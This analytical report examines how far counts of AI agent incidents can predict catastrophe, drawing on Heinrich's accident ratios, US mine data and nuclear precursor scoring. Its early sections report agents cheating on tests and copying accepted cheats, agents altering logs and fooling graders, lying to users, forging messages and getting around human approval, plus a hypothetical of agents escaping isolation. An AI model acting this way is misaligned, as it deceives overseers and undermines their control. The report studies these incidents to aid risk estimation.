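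When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These were live teams, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which problem they had. In a controlled version, Vaid planted the record, and the same model cheated 44% of the time when the record showed no accepted cheat and 96% of the time when it showed one. Two other models reacted in the same way: GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

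Catching the cheat was only a partial remedy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors, without labels showing which work had been accepted, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The problem itself may explain some of that gap, since a problem that leads many agents to cheat will tend to produce cheaters next to one another. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

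Suppose each of 16 agents on a team would cheat 7% of the time when working alone. If they act independently, about one will cheat on average, and the chance that all 16 cheat is less than one in a billion billion. If nearly all of them copy the first accepted cheat, there is still about a 69% chance that at least one agent supplies it, and most of the team then follows. A forecaster who multiplied the individual probabilities would dismiss widespread cheating even though it is quite likely in that case.

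These figures can't be applied directly to other agents. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

The July agents were not a random sample either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them methods and excuses for something they were inclined to do anyway. If so, the behavior spread between agents less than it appeared to, but the agents were still not independent, because they shared the inclination.

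Vaid's sample size illustrates the counting problem. The network experiment contributes 9,167 to the study's total of 20,111 agents, but that figure counts 2,292 agents once in each of four rounds, and those agents belonged to just 12 networks. The larger numbers are relevant to how an agent reacts to a cheating neighbor, with an allowance for correlation, but there are only 12 observations for estimating how often cheating takes over a whole network.

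The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's agents. The 1,200 agents are evidence of how that model behaves once it has found such a board. To estimate the chance that a board forms at all, it is better to count separate occasions. There were three between May and July, all involving the same company and the same leaky service. The estimate also needs a measure of exposure, which is the number of occasions on which large groups of agents could have communicated, including those on which they did nothing wrong. OpenAI's accounts of the attack do not give that number.

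### Public tallies

Several organizations keep running counts that cover more than the eight incidents. These counts differ so much in what they include that their totals cannot be compared.

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported anonymously. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it picked the most interesting of its own cases after a quick review. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and only three from OpenAI. This difference probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its models behave.

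The catalogue is more useful for judging severity than frequency. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. In five, its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But METR warns that companies may have failed to notice or report much worse incidents.

A much larger count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization that searches social media for "scheming", its term for the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, expressed suspicion or surprise, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model narrowed these to 183,420. Another scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895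 posts scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Nearly three-quarters of these scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehavior. One scored 8, and none scored 9.

The researchers excluded incidents that happened in experiments. Read literally, that rule would exclude most of the 2026 break-ins, which began in tests. METR's catalogue includes misbehavior during tests, as long as nobody designed the test to provoke it, so the two lists may have very few cases in common.

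Monthly incidents in the Centre's data rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 to 319. To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which rose only 1.7-fold. The difference is decent evidence that more than the amount of discussion had changed. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that agents had become worse behaved. New and more independent coding agents came out during the same months, so people may have been using agents far more, and users may have become better at posting convincing evidence. These explanations cannot be separated without data on how many interactions gave an agent the opportunity to misbehave but did not lead to misbehaviour.

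The Centre's count jumped again in the summer, from 158 incidents in June to 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If incidents were independent and occurred at a steady rate, this increase would be far too large to be due to chance. But the month to March 12 had even more incidents, 319, and June may have been unusually quiet. The same report gives a total of 1,664 for 2026, which averages about 238 a month if it covers January to July.

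OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. People who read about it may well have looked harder at what their own agents were doing and been quicker to post screenshots. A count of this kind is roughly a product:

reported incidents = opportunities × chance of an incident × chance that someone notices and reports it

If use rose 50% and the reporting rate rose 30%, the count would rise by a factor of 1.95, almost exactly the reported jump, with no change in how agents behave. These numbers are invented, and the true figures could be quite different. Agents might have become worse while reporting stayed the same, and the total alone would not distinguish the two cases.

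Counts based on news have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of every kind, added 148 incidents from May through July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it had captured only a small fraction of their cases, perhaps because incidents such as a deleted database seldom make the news. The OECD's monitor lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards from news reports. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for the growth in AI coverage, but the volume of news is a poor substitute for the number of times people used an agent.

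### What California and New York require

Mandatory reporting could remove some of this dependence on publicity. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's SB 53. That law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

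- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

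None of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the last item could plausibly apply. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside it, because the company found no attempt to evade oversight. The Hugging Face attack could be argued either way. Agents tried to fool an automated grader and altered some records of their own actions, during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception.

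SB 53 covers near misses only if they involve deceiving the developer. If an agent got into a hospital's computers through an open connection, the developer would not have to report it as long as the agent did not deceive the developer and nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its final wording largely follows California's law, so it probably leaves out most of the same near misses. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale and treats disclosure standards as an open question.

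The California reports also lack exposure data. A developer must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how many agents the developer was running. From 2027 the state must publish anonymized annual summaries. If those summaries showed a rise from two incidents to four, agents could have become twice as dangerous, or companies could have been running twice as many of them. US nuclear regulators can estimate incident rates more easily because reactor operators must report many faults that hurt nobody and the number of reactor-years is public.

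## Heinrich's accident ratios and the evidence for and against them

The quickest way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a count of incidents is to assume a fixed ratio of small accidents to large ones and divide the count by it. Herbert Heinrich proposed such a ratio for workplace accidents in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, drawing on an insurance company's records. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

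Heinrich defined a "major injury" as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and he noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 lost-workday injuries in a single year. The director thought this confirmed the ratio, but all 31 cases were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

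In the late 1960s, Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a new ratio of 1 major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no injury or damage. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, lists several more ratios. In 1972, Fletcher studied 50 plants of one multinational company and found 175 near misses and damage-only accidents per major injury. In 1975, Tye used reports from 2,000 businesses and found 400 no-injury incidents per death. A ConocoPhillips pyramid from 2003 has 3,000 near misses per death, but that number is only an estimate.

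People who cite the triangle may be making any of three claims:

- Severe accidents are rarer than mild ones.
- The proportion between them is fixed, so anyone who knows the number of mild accidents can calculate the number of severe ones.
- Reducing mild accidents reduces severe ones in proportion, so half as many scratches means half as many deaths.

Hardly anyone disputes that severe accidents are rarer than minor ones, but the idea that the two occur in a fixed proportion is much harder to defend. Rebbitt reproduces British figures showing 48 no-injury accidents per reportable injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Proportions also change over time. In British labor surveys, there were about 12 other injuries for each major one in 1990 and about 20 in 1995–96.

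### The missing data

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because his files are lost. Manuele asked a co-author of the book's fifth edition about the research and learned that the new authors had relied entirely on the earlier editions.

Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents, without explaining why. In 1931 he said they all had the same cause. In the second edition they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. He first gave the size of his study, over 5,000 cases, in the fourth edition in 1959. If those cases fitted the ratio, more than 4,500 of them caused no injury. Manuele doubts that such a database ever existed, since companies rarely opened a file on an accident without an injury.

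Paul Difford replied to Manuele that no research shows Heinrich was wrong. That may be so, but a forecaster who wants to divide the number of near misses by 300 to estimate the number of serious accidents needs some reason to think that ratio is right.

### Deaths and earlier incidents at 27,446 mines

Most ratio studies pool accidents from whole industries. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) instead followed individual workplaces over time, a much better test. It used the accident reports that US mines must file with the government, covering 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. There were 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death during a year. For each mine, the study compared deaths in one year with the number of lesser incidents the year before.

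The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of a death double with each additional incident in the previous year, and 1 would mean no connection. The last column of the table controls for hours worked and the other three types of incident, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Incident in the previous year | Number reported | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with controls |
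|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

Exposure probably explains most of the drop from 6.63 to 1.37. A mine with a thousand workers will have more injuries of every kind, and more deaths, than a gravel pit with five, even if an hour's work is equally safe at both. In the controlled model, doubling the hours worked is associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a death.

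With the controls in place, ordinary injuries no longer helped predict deaths, but near misses still did, though only slightly. Each additional near miss at a mine was associated with 2% higher odds of a death the next year, so ten more were associated with odds about 22% higher. The operators of a mine with many near misses therefore have reason to worry.

The results don't support a fixed ratio, as Yorio and Moore conclude. The raw counts don't form a triangle, because mines reported far fewer events without injury than injuries with lost days. Yorio and Moore also estimate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, but they seem to have divided one percentage increase by another to get this number. Odds ratios multiply, so the figures without controls imply about 25 near misses and those with controls about 16. The estimate depends too much on the choice of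 model to be much use for prediction.

A triangle did appear when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted instead of using the official categories. After controlling for hours, mines with 17 to 100 such days had 1.75 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none, and mines with more than 100 had 2.69 times the odds. This evidence is weaker than if they had chosen the groups in advance, because they tried various cut-offs and reported the ones that separated the groups most clearly.

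The near misses in this study were also unusually serious, because mines only have to report events on a fixed list, such as large fires, trapped workers and unplanned roof falls. About three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. The model does not control for the type of mine, and nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, where a roof fall is almost impossible. Reports of roof falls may therefore partly be a sign that a mine is underground, and underground mines could be more dangerous for other reasons.

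Yorio and Moore think that reducing lesser incidents should bring "a decline of an unknown proportion" in severe ones. Even that claim goes somewhat beyond their data, because bad management could cause both near misses and deaths without either leading to the other. In *The "safety triangle"* (2018), an interview published by NIOSH, the government institute where both researchers work, Yorio lists the search for common causes as a next step.

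### When small and large accidents have different causes

Manuele mainly objects to the claim about proportional reduction. In his experience, many serious injuries are one-off events with complicated causes, and similar incidents rarely appear in the records beforehand. He examined more than 1,700 investigation reports but judged that about 80% had inadequate information on causes. The reports are therefore weak evidence for either Heinrich's theory or Manuele's.

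His insurance figures are more persuasive. The frequency of US workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, but small claims fell much faster than large ones. Between 1999 and 2003, the reduction in claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the reduction in claims below $2,000. Rising medical costs might explain part of the gap, since they push claims for the same injury into a higher band. But that effect would have to be large for severe injuries to have fallen at the same rate as minor ones.

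Mike Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards killing the company's workers had nothing to do with the ones causing sprains and strains. When his team told senior managers this, belief in Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier". Yorio and Moore cite studies with mixed results. One found different causes for mild and severe accidents, and another, on British railways, found the same causes for both.

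How much a drop in accidents reduces severe injuries depends on which accidents are prevented. In a hypothetical warehouse, workers trip 1,000 times a year and fall from a height 10 times. One in 1,000 trips and half of the falls cause a severe injury, so the warehouse can expect six severe injuries a year, one from trips and five from falls. Halving the trips would cut total accidents by nearly 50% but severe injuries by only 8%. Halving the falls would cut total accidents by less than 1% but severe injuries by 42%.

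For this reason, some safety researchers sort minor incidents by their potential to kill or seriously injure someone, regardless of the harm they did. A trip on a flat floor and a dropped girder that misses everyone both count as no-injury accidents in Heinrich's scheme, but only the girder gives much warning of deaths. Rebbitt cites a study by the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology that suggests focusing on minor incidents was not effective at reducing major ones.

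The best-known example of the danger is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, but injuries such as cuts and sprains reveal little about the risk of a distillation tower overflowing. A review panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were acceptably safe.

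BP had warnings that were a far better guide to the disaster than minor injuries were. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the same vent system. Two caused fires, and in the other six a cloud of flammable vapor formed near the ground but did not explode.

### Ratios within one hazard

Heinrich's defenders can accept most of this criticism. Difford rejects both a universal ratio and the idea that fewer minor injuries mean proportionally fewer major ones. He thinks the triangle's users have missed Heinrich's real message, which was to look for causes that accidents share. Rebbitt says universal ratios fail because industries and companies vary widely, and suggests that each company build a pyramid from its own records.

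On this view, a ratio can hold within one hazard even when no overall ratio exists. In the hypothetical warehouse, 1 in 1,000 trips and 1 in 2 falls cause a severe injury. If the warehouse has fewer trips or fewer falls, those proportions stay the same, but the combined ratio changes because the mix of accidents has changed. Manuele's strongest example against Heinrich is a construction worker who steps backward into an open hole on the tenth floor. Heinrich's numbers would give that worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt. This is a good argument against using one ratio for every hazard, but falls from the tenth floor could still have a ratio of their own, presumably one with very few escapes.

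Manuele makes an exception for work that involves a high-energy source, such as moving vehicles or electricity, where he accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones. The near misses at the mines fit that exception, because a falling roof has a lot of energy whether or not anyone is under it.

A ratio within one hazard is an estimate of the chance that an incident of that kind turns out badly. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. If the warehouse puts up safety nets, the old ratio for falls is out of date, and the manager has to collect new data or work out how much difference the nets make.

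### Dividing AI incidents by 300

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had counted 1,664 incidents of suspected scheming from social media posts by August 9, 2026, according to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a Chinese news brief. At Heinrich's ratio of 300 to 1, we would expect about 5.5 catastrophes from that many incidents, but none has occurred. If 5.5 were the right expectation and the incidents were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.4%.

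Other ratios give quite different answers:

| Source of the ratio | Small events per major one | Catastrophes predicted from 1,664 incidents | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher | 175 | 9.5 | 0.007% |
| Heinrich | 300 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| Tye | 400 | 4.2 | 1.6% |
| Bird and Germain | 600 | 2.8 | 6% |
| ConocoPhillips | 3,000 | 0.6 | 57% |
| British construction | 3,569 | 0.5 | 63% |

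There is no good reason to prefer any of these rows for AI. The choice of incident count matters as much as the choice of row. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at AI companies, most not known to have caused harm. Even 10,000 incidents would imply 33 catastrophes by Heinrich's ratio, while the 44 cases in METR's catalogue would imply about a seventh of one.

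The absence of a catastrophe is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of the 1,664 incidents had the same chance of ending in catastrophe, seeing none would rule out only chances above about 1 in 555, at 95% confidence. The chance could still be 1 in 1,000, which would be alarming with hundreds of new incidents a month, or 1 in a million, which might not be.

The division fails mainly because the incidents do not share a path to catastrophe. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, describes incidents ranging from relatively minor rule-breaking to AI systems lying to users and getting around requirements for human approval. DoNews mentions an agent forging messages from its user. Some of these could be early steps toward something much worse, but many are probably more like the warehouse's trips than its falls.

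Even a complete count of one well-defined type of incident, without the gaps in social media reports, would not show how often such incidents lead to catastrophe. To learn that 1 in 1,000 trips causes a severe injury, someone has to observe severe injuries from trips, and nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control. Any ratio therefore has to come from another field, and Heinrich's came from factories, with a worst category that included routine insurance claims. Models also change within months, and a ratio from agents that could do little damage would be a poor guide to agents that can break into a company's servers, even if both misbehaved equally often.

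A ratio can still be useful for a single type of incident if the developer has seen both the small events and the larger ones. In another invented example, a developer records every attempt by an agent to reach a network outside its test environment. Over two years, it blocks 16,000 attempts and 16 get through, or one for every 1,000 blocked. In the next quarter, it blocks 2,000 and 8 get through, when the old ratio predicts 2. If escapes are independent, a jump that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Isolation may have become weaker, or the agents may have become better at getting past it. The developer should find out which, even though none of the escapes has caused serious harm.

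Rebbitt recommends ratios for this purpose, with upper and lower limits that prompt a closer look. He also suggests comparing near-miss reports with injuries to see how well reporting works. If the developer's blocked attempts fell by half while escapes stayed the same, the agents might be behaving better, but the logging might also have stopped working.

These ratios describe only the step from an attempt to an escape. They cannot be used to estimate the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, because no records of that step exist. A forecaster has to estimate that chance by judging how likely the barriers that remained after each escape were to fail.

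## How nuclear regulators score near misses

Since 1979, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have estimated how likely incidents at reactors were to end in core damage, given the safeguards that remained. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. The analysts calculate this probability from a model of the plant, so they don't need a fixed ratio of small accidents to large ones.

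### Why the program began

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated the risk from commercial reactors by tracing possible chains of failures and estimating the probability of each step. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis advised the agency to make more use of experience from working plants, and to apply the same kind of analysis to precursors, or near misses, as they occurred.

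On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away. A relief valve then stuck open, and the reactor suffered severe core damage. An NRC inquiry concluded that both the utilities and the agency had to study operating experience systematically across the industry. The Accident Sequence Precursor program began that summer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recalls that the main questions then were how likely another Three Mile Island was and how close other plants had already come.

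A relief valve of the same kind had failed at least once before, in September 1977, when one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that this event would have ended in core damage.

### From an event report to a score

US law requires plant operators to report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their licenses. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute".

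The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports for the NRC. Its reviewers look for events such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or the failure of a major safety system. They also keep any other event that their experience suggests could have led to core damage. Screening removes about 85% of reports. In 2024, operators filed 165 reports and screening removed 141, leaving 24 to analyze, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The laboratory does not review security reports, so the scores leave out sabotage and other attacks.

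An analyst then examines each remaining event. A rough calculation is often enough to rule an event out. The others go through a detailed analysis based on event trees. An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event through each barrier, with a probability that the barrier fails. In outline, the analyst does the following:

1. Establish what happened, and find the part of the plant's risk model that matches it. If the model lacks something important, add it.
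2. Set every safeguard that failed to "failed". Leave the rest at their normal failure rates, including any that worked on the day.
3. Calculate a first score that assumes staff could not have repaired anything important.
4. Lower the score to allow for repairs or alternatives that staff could realistically have managed.
5. Vary the uncertain assumptions to see how much the score changes.

Analysts therefore give a barrier no extra credit for having worked. A pump that started when the plant needed it might have failed on another day, and analysts want to know how much protection the plant had left.

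The allowance for recovery is easy to abuse, because after an event people can usually think of something that would have helped. The NRC therefore counts recovery only if the plant already had the alternative equipment, written procedures for using it and staff trained to do so, and if there was enough time. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC conference paper, explains that the calculation represents a failure that did occur by the chance that staff could not have recovered from it.

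A second analyst and the head of the branch check every result. Since 2024, the plant's operator has had 30 days to comment on every preliminary precursor analysis; before that, it saw only those with high scores. Operators benefit from lower scores, but the NRC generally expects them to provide documents supporting any change they propose. In 1998, the agency's commissioners also ordered the program to stay independent of licensing, so that the people who score a plant's incidents do not also license it.

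The program uses two scores. If an initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any other failures. This is the nuclear equivalent of the conditional probability of catastrophe, the chance that an incident would have ended in catastrophe given the barriers that remained. If a safeguard was broken but no event required it, the analyst calculates how much the broken safeguard increased the probability of core damage while it was out of service. If both scores apply, the higher one is the official result.

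An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant precursor", which the NRC must report to Congress. An initiating event must also score higher than a simple loss of feedwater or of the plant's usual means of cooling would at the same plant. This requirement often raises the threshold for precursors above 1 in a million, and it keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

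### A small event tree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has two diesel generators for when it loses outside power, and each fails 2% of the time. If both fail, staff have a few hours to restore power some other way, and they fail 10% of the time. The core is damaged only if both generators and the staff fail.

| Generator A | Generator B | Staff restore power | Result | Chance in an ordinary power loss | Chance if generator A has failed |
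|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 98% | 0 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | 1.96% | 98% |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.036% | 1.8% |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.004% | 0.2% |

An ordinary power loss scores 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000. If generator A fails to start, the analyst replaces the first 0.02 with 1, and the score rises 50-fold to 2 in 1,000. That makes the event a significant precursor even though generator B started and the reactor was unharmed.

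Allowing for recovery can change an event's category. If staff would have had a 90% chance of restarting generator A from the control room, the analyst enters 0.1 as its failure probability instead of 1. The score drops to 2 in 10,000, and the event is no longer classed as significant.

Now suppose the plant never loses outside power, but a test shows that generator A has been broken for three months. If plants lose outside power about 0.04 times a year, the chance of losing it during those months was about 1%. With the generator broken, a power loss would have had a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage, instead of 4 in 100,000. Multiplying the increase in that chance by 1% gives a score of about 2 in 100,000. The event is still a precursor, but its score is a hundred times lower than for the same broken generator during a real power loss.

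A brief overlap between two faults can add more risk than a single fault that lasts for months. If generator B was out for maintenance during five of the days when generator A was broken, only the staff's improvised repairs could have kept a power loss from causing core damage. Those five days would score between 5 and 6 in 100,000, nearly three times as much as three months with only generator A broken. NRC analysts therefore search up to a year of the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped with the one they are scoring.

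All these figures depend on the assumption that the generators fail independently. In 1971 both generators at the Robinson plant failed a test for the same reason, after workers had moved the generators' new oil-pressure switches to a wall about 15 feet away. If generator B failed 20% of the time when A had failed, instead of 2%, the score for a power loss in which A fails would rise from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in 100. Allowing for a common cause can therefore change a score more than changing most of the other assumptions.

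### The events that scored highest

The program's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka searched about 19,400 reports, reviewed 529 in detail and found 169 precursors. They classed 52 of these as significant, and human error contributed to about 38% of those 52.

They also combined the scores into an accident rate for the whole industry. The plants had operated for a total of 432 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The study's estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison gives the figure as 2.3 per 1,000, which happens to be the rate from counting Three Mile Island alone, as one accident in 432 reactor-years.

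Three events account for most of the upper figure. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because core damage occurred. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 scored about 0.4, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 scored 0.25. These add up to 1.65 expected accidents, or 3.8 per 1,000 reactor-years. The next 23 events on the list together add about 0.25.

For 1980 and 1981, analysts found 58 precursors and estimated 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about 14 times lower than Sattison's figure for the earlier period. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. This is plausible, since the NRC ordered many changes after Three Mile Island. Some of the drop may also have been luck, because the first study's estimate would have been below 1 per 1,000 reactor-years without its three worst events.

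The NRC's list of significant precursors from 1969 onward has 57 entries, leaving out Three Mile Island because the core was damaged. Forty-one date from before 1980 and only four from after 1986. The most recent is another event at Davis-Besse, in February 2002, which scored 6 in 1,000. Cracks had developed in the nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel, and the lid itself had deteriorated. Debris could also have clogged the sump that collects leaked water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps might not have worked properly while reusing it. No accident was under way, but these faults made a serious leak more likely and reduced the plant's chance of coping with one.

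Davis-Besse also shows why the program scores everything that was wrong at a plant together. Another NRC program rates each mistake by the operator separately, so it could underestimate the risk from a combination like this. The NRC still publishes precursor results every year, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Significant precursors also belong in its yearly report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, and it reported none at a commercial nuclear plant for fiscal 2025.

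### The industry's objections

The first study's accident rate was well above earlier estimates, and the nuclear industry disputed it. The most detailed criticism came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organization. Science Applications, the company that employed Minarick and Kukielka, then asked a separate team of its staff to review the study and the criticism. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that INPO considered 14 of the study's 52 significant events not significant and gave lower scores to all but one of the events it rescored.

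The largest disagreements were over the worst events. The study gave the Browns Ferry fire a 39% chance of core damage, while INPO put it below 0.4%. The fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it burned through cables that controlled much of the plant's safety equipment. The two sides used similar event trees but gave the barriers very different chances of failure:

| Barrier | Chance of failure, first study | Chance of failure, INPO |
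|---|---|---|
| Pumping in water at high pressure | 100% | 5% |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 25% | 6% |
| Pumping in water at low pressure | 10% | 1% |

The core is damaged if high-pressure pumping fails and staff then either cannot lower the pressure or lower it but cannot pump in water. With INPO's figures, the probability of this is 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.35%. With the study's figures for the same three barriers, it is 33%. The study also includes a branch for long-term cooling, which brings its total to 39%.

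Much of the gap comes from the first barrier. The fire disabled the main high-pressure systems, but one small pump kept working throughout. Basin and colleagues calculate that operators could have opened a single valve to increase its flow enough to keep the fuel covered. Instead, they lowered the pressure and used other pumps, and later lost control of the relief valves for more than three hours.

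INPO was probably right that 100% was too pessimistic, since a usable pump was available. But its figure of 5% is also hard to defend, because it relied partly on repairs that staff were still attempting, and nobody can know how reliably operators in a burning plant would have thought of the extra valve. Basin and colleagues point out that a more detailed event tree could give yet another answer.

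The two sides also disagreed about normal failure rates. The first study had calculated many of these from the precursors. According to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983), it weighted each failure by the chance that staff could not quickly fix it, added up the weights, and divided by the estimated number of times the system had been needed. The backup feedwater pumps had eight failures, which counted as about six after weighting. One counted as only a tenth of a failure because, although missing fuses had stopped the pumps from starting automatically, operators could start them by hand. The study put the pumps' failure rate at 1.1 in 1,000, while INPO's figure was about a fifth of that. Neither figure suits every plant, because the pumps' reliability varied as much as a hundredfold between plants.

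Basin and colleagues conceded much of INPO's case. They wrote that the industry-wide rate was only a rough "indicator" of past performance, not a reliable accident rate, and that comparing it directly with the result of a detailed risk study of one plant had no real meaning. They also accepted that the rate could not predict the future, since plants had changed their equipment and procedures in response to the events it counted. But they defended the scores as a reasonable way to rank events.

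The study's ranking was open to dispute. Rancho Seco was third on its list with a score of 25%, but INPO scored it below 0.04% and ranked it 16th. The company's reviewers acknowledged that a different ranking might be equally valid. They also mention another critic's suggestion to rank events simply by how many barriers remained. That would avoid many arguments about probabilities, but it would treat a reliable barrier and a poor one as equal.

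The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report acknowledges these limits, saying that its estimated accident rate could be two to three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. In an NRC statement of the program's objectives, finding the most dangerous sequences of events comes first and estimating an overall accident rate comes last. The agency did not adopt INPO's scores for the two disputed events, and its 2024 list still gives Browns Ferry 0.4 and Rancho Seco 0.3.

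### Adding the scores together

If each score is the chance that an event would have ended in an accident, it seems natural to add them up:

estimated accident rate = sum of scores ÷ reactor-years

But this can count the same path to an accident twice. Suppose a plant has a fault that requires its backup system once every ten years on average, and the backup is down 1% of the time. An accident occurs if the backup is down when the fault happens. Over 1,000 years of operation, we would expect 100 faults and one accident.

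An analyst who scores the faults gives each of the 100 a score of 0.01, the normal chance that the backup is down, for a correct total of 1. Another analyst scores the outages instead. The backup is down for 10 of the 1,000 years, and in that time one fault should arrive and cause an accident, so the total is again 1 (or 0.99 if the analyst subtracts the normal risk). But if the program scores both faults and outages, the total is about 2, twice the true figure.

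Both analysts are estimating the risk of the same accident, but one starts from the fault and estimates the chance that the backup is down, while the other starts from the backup outage and estimates the chance of a fault.

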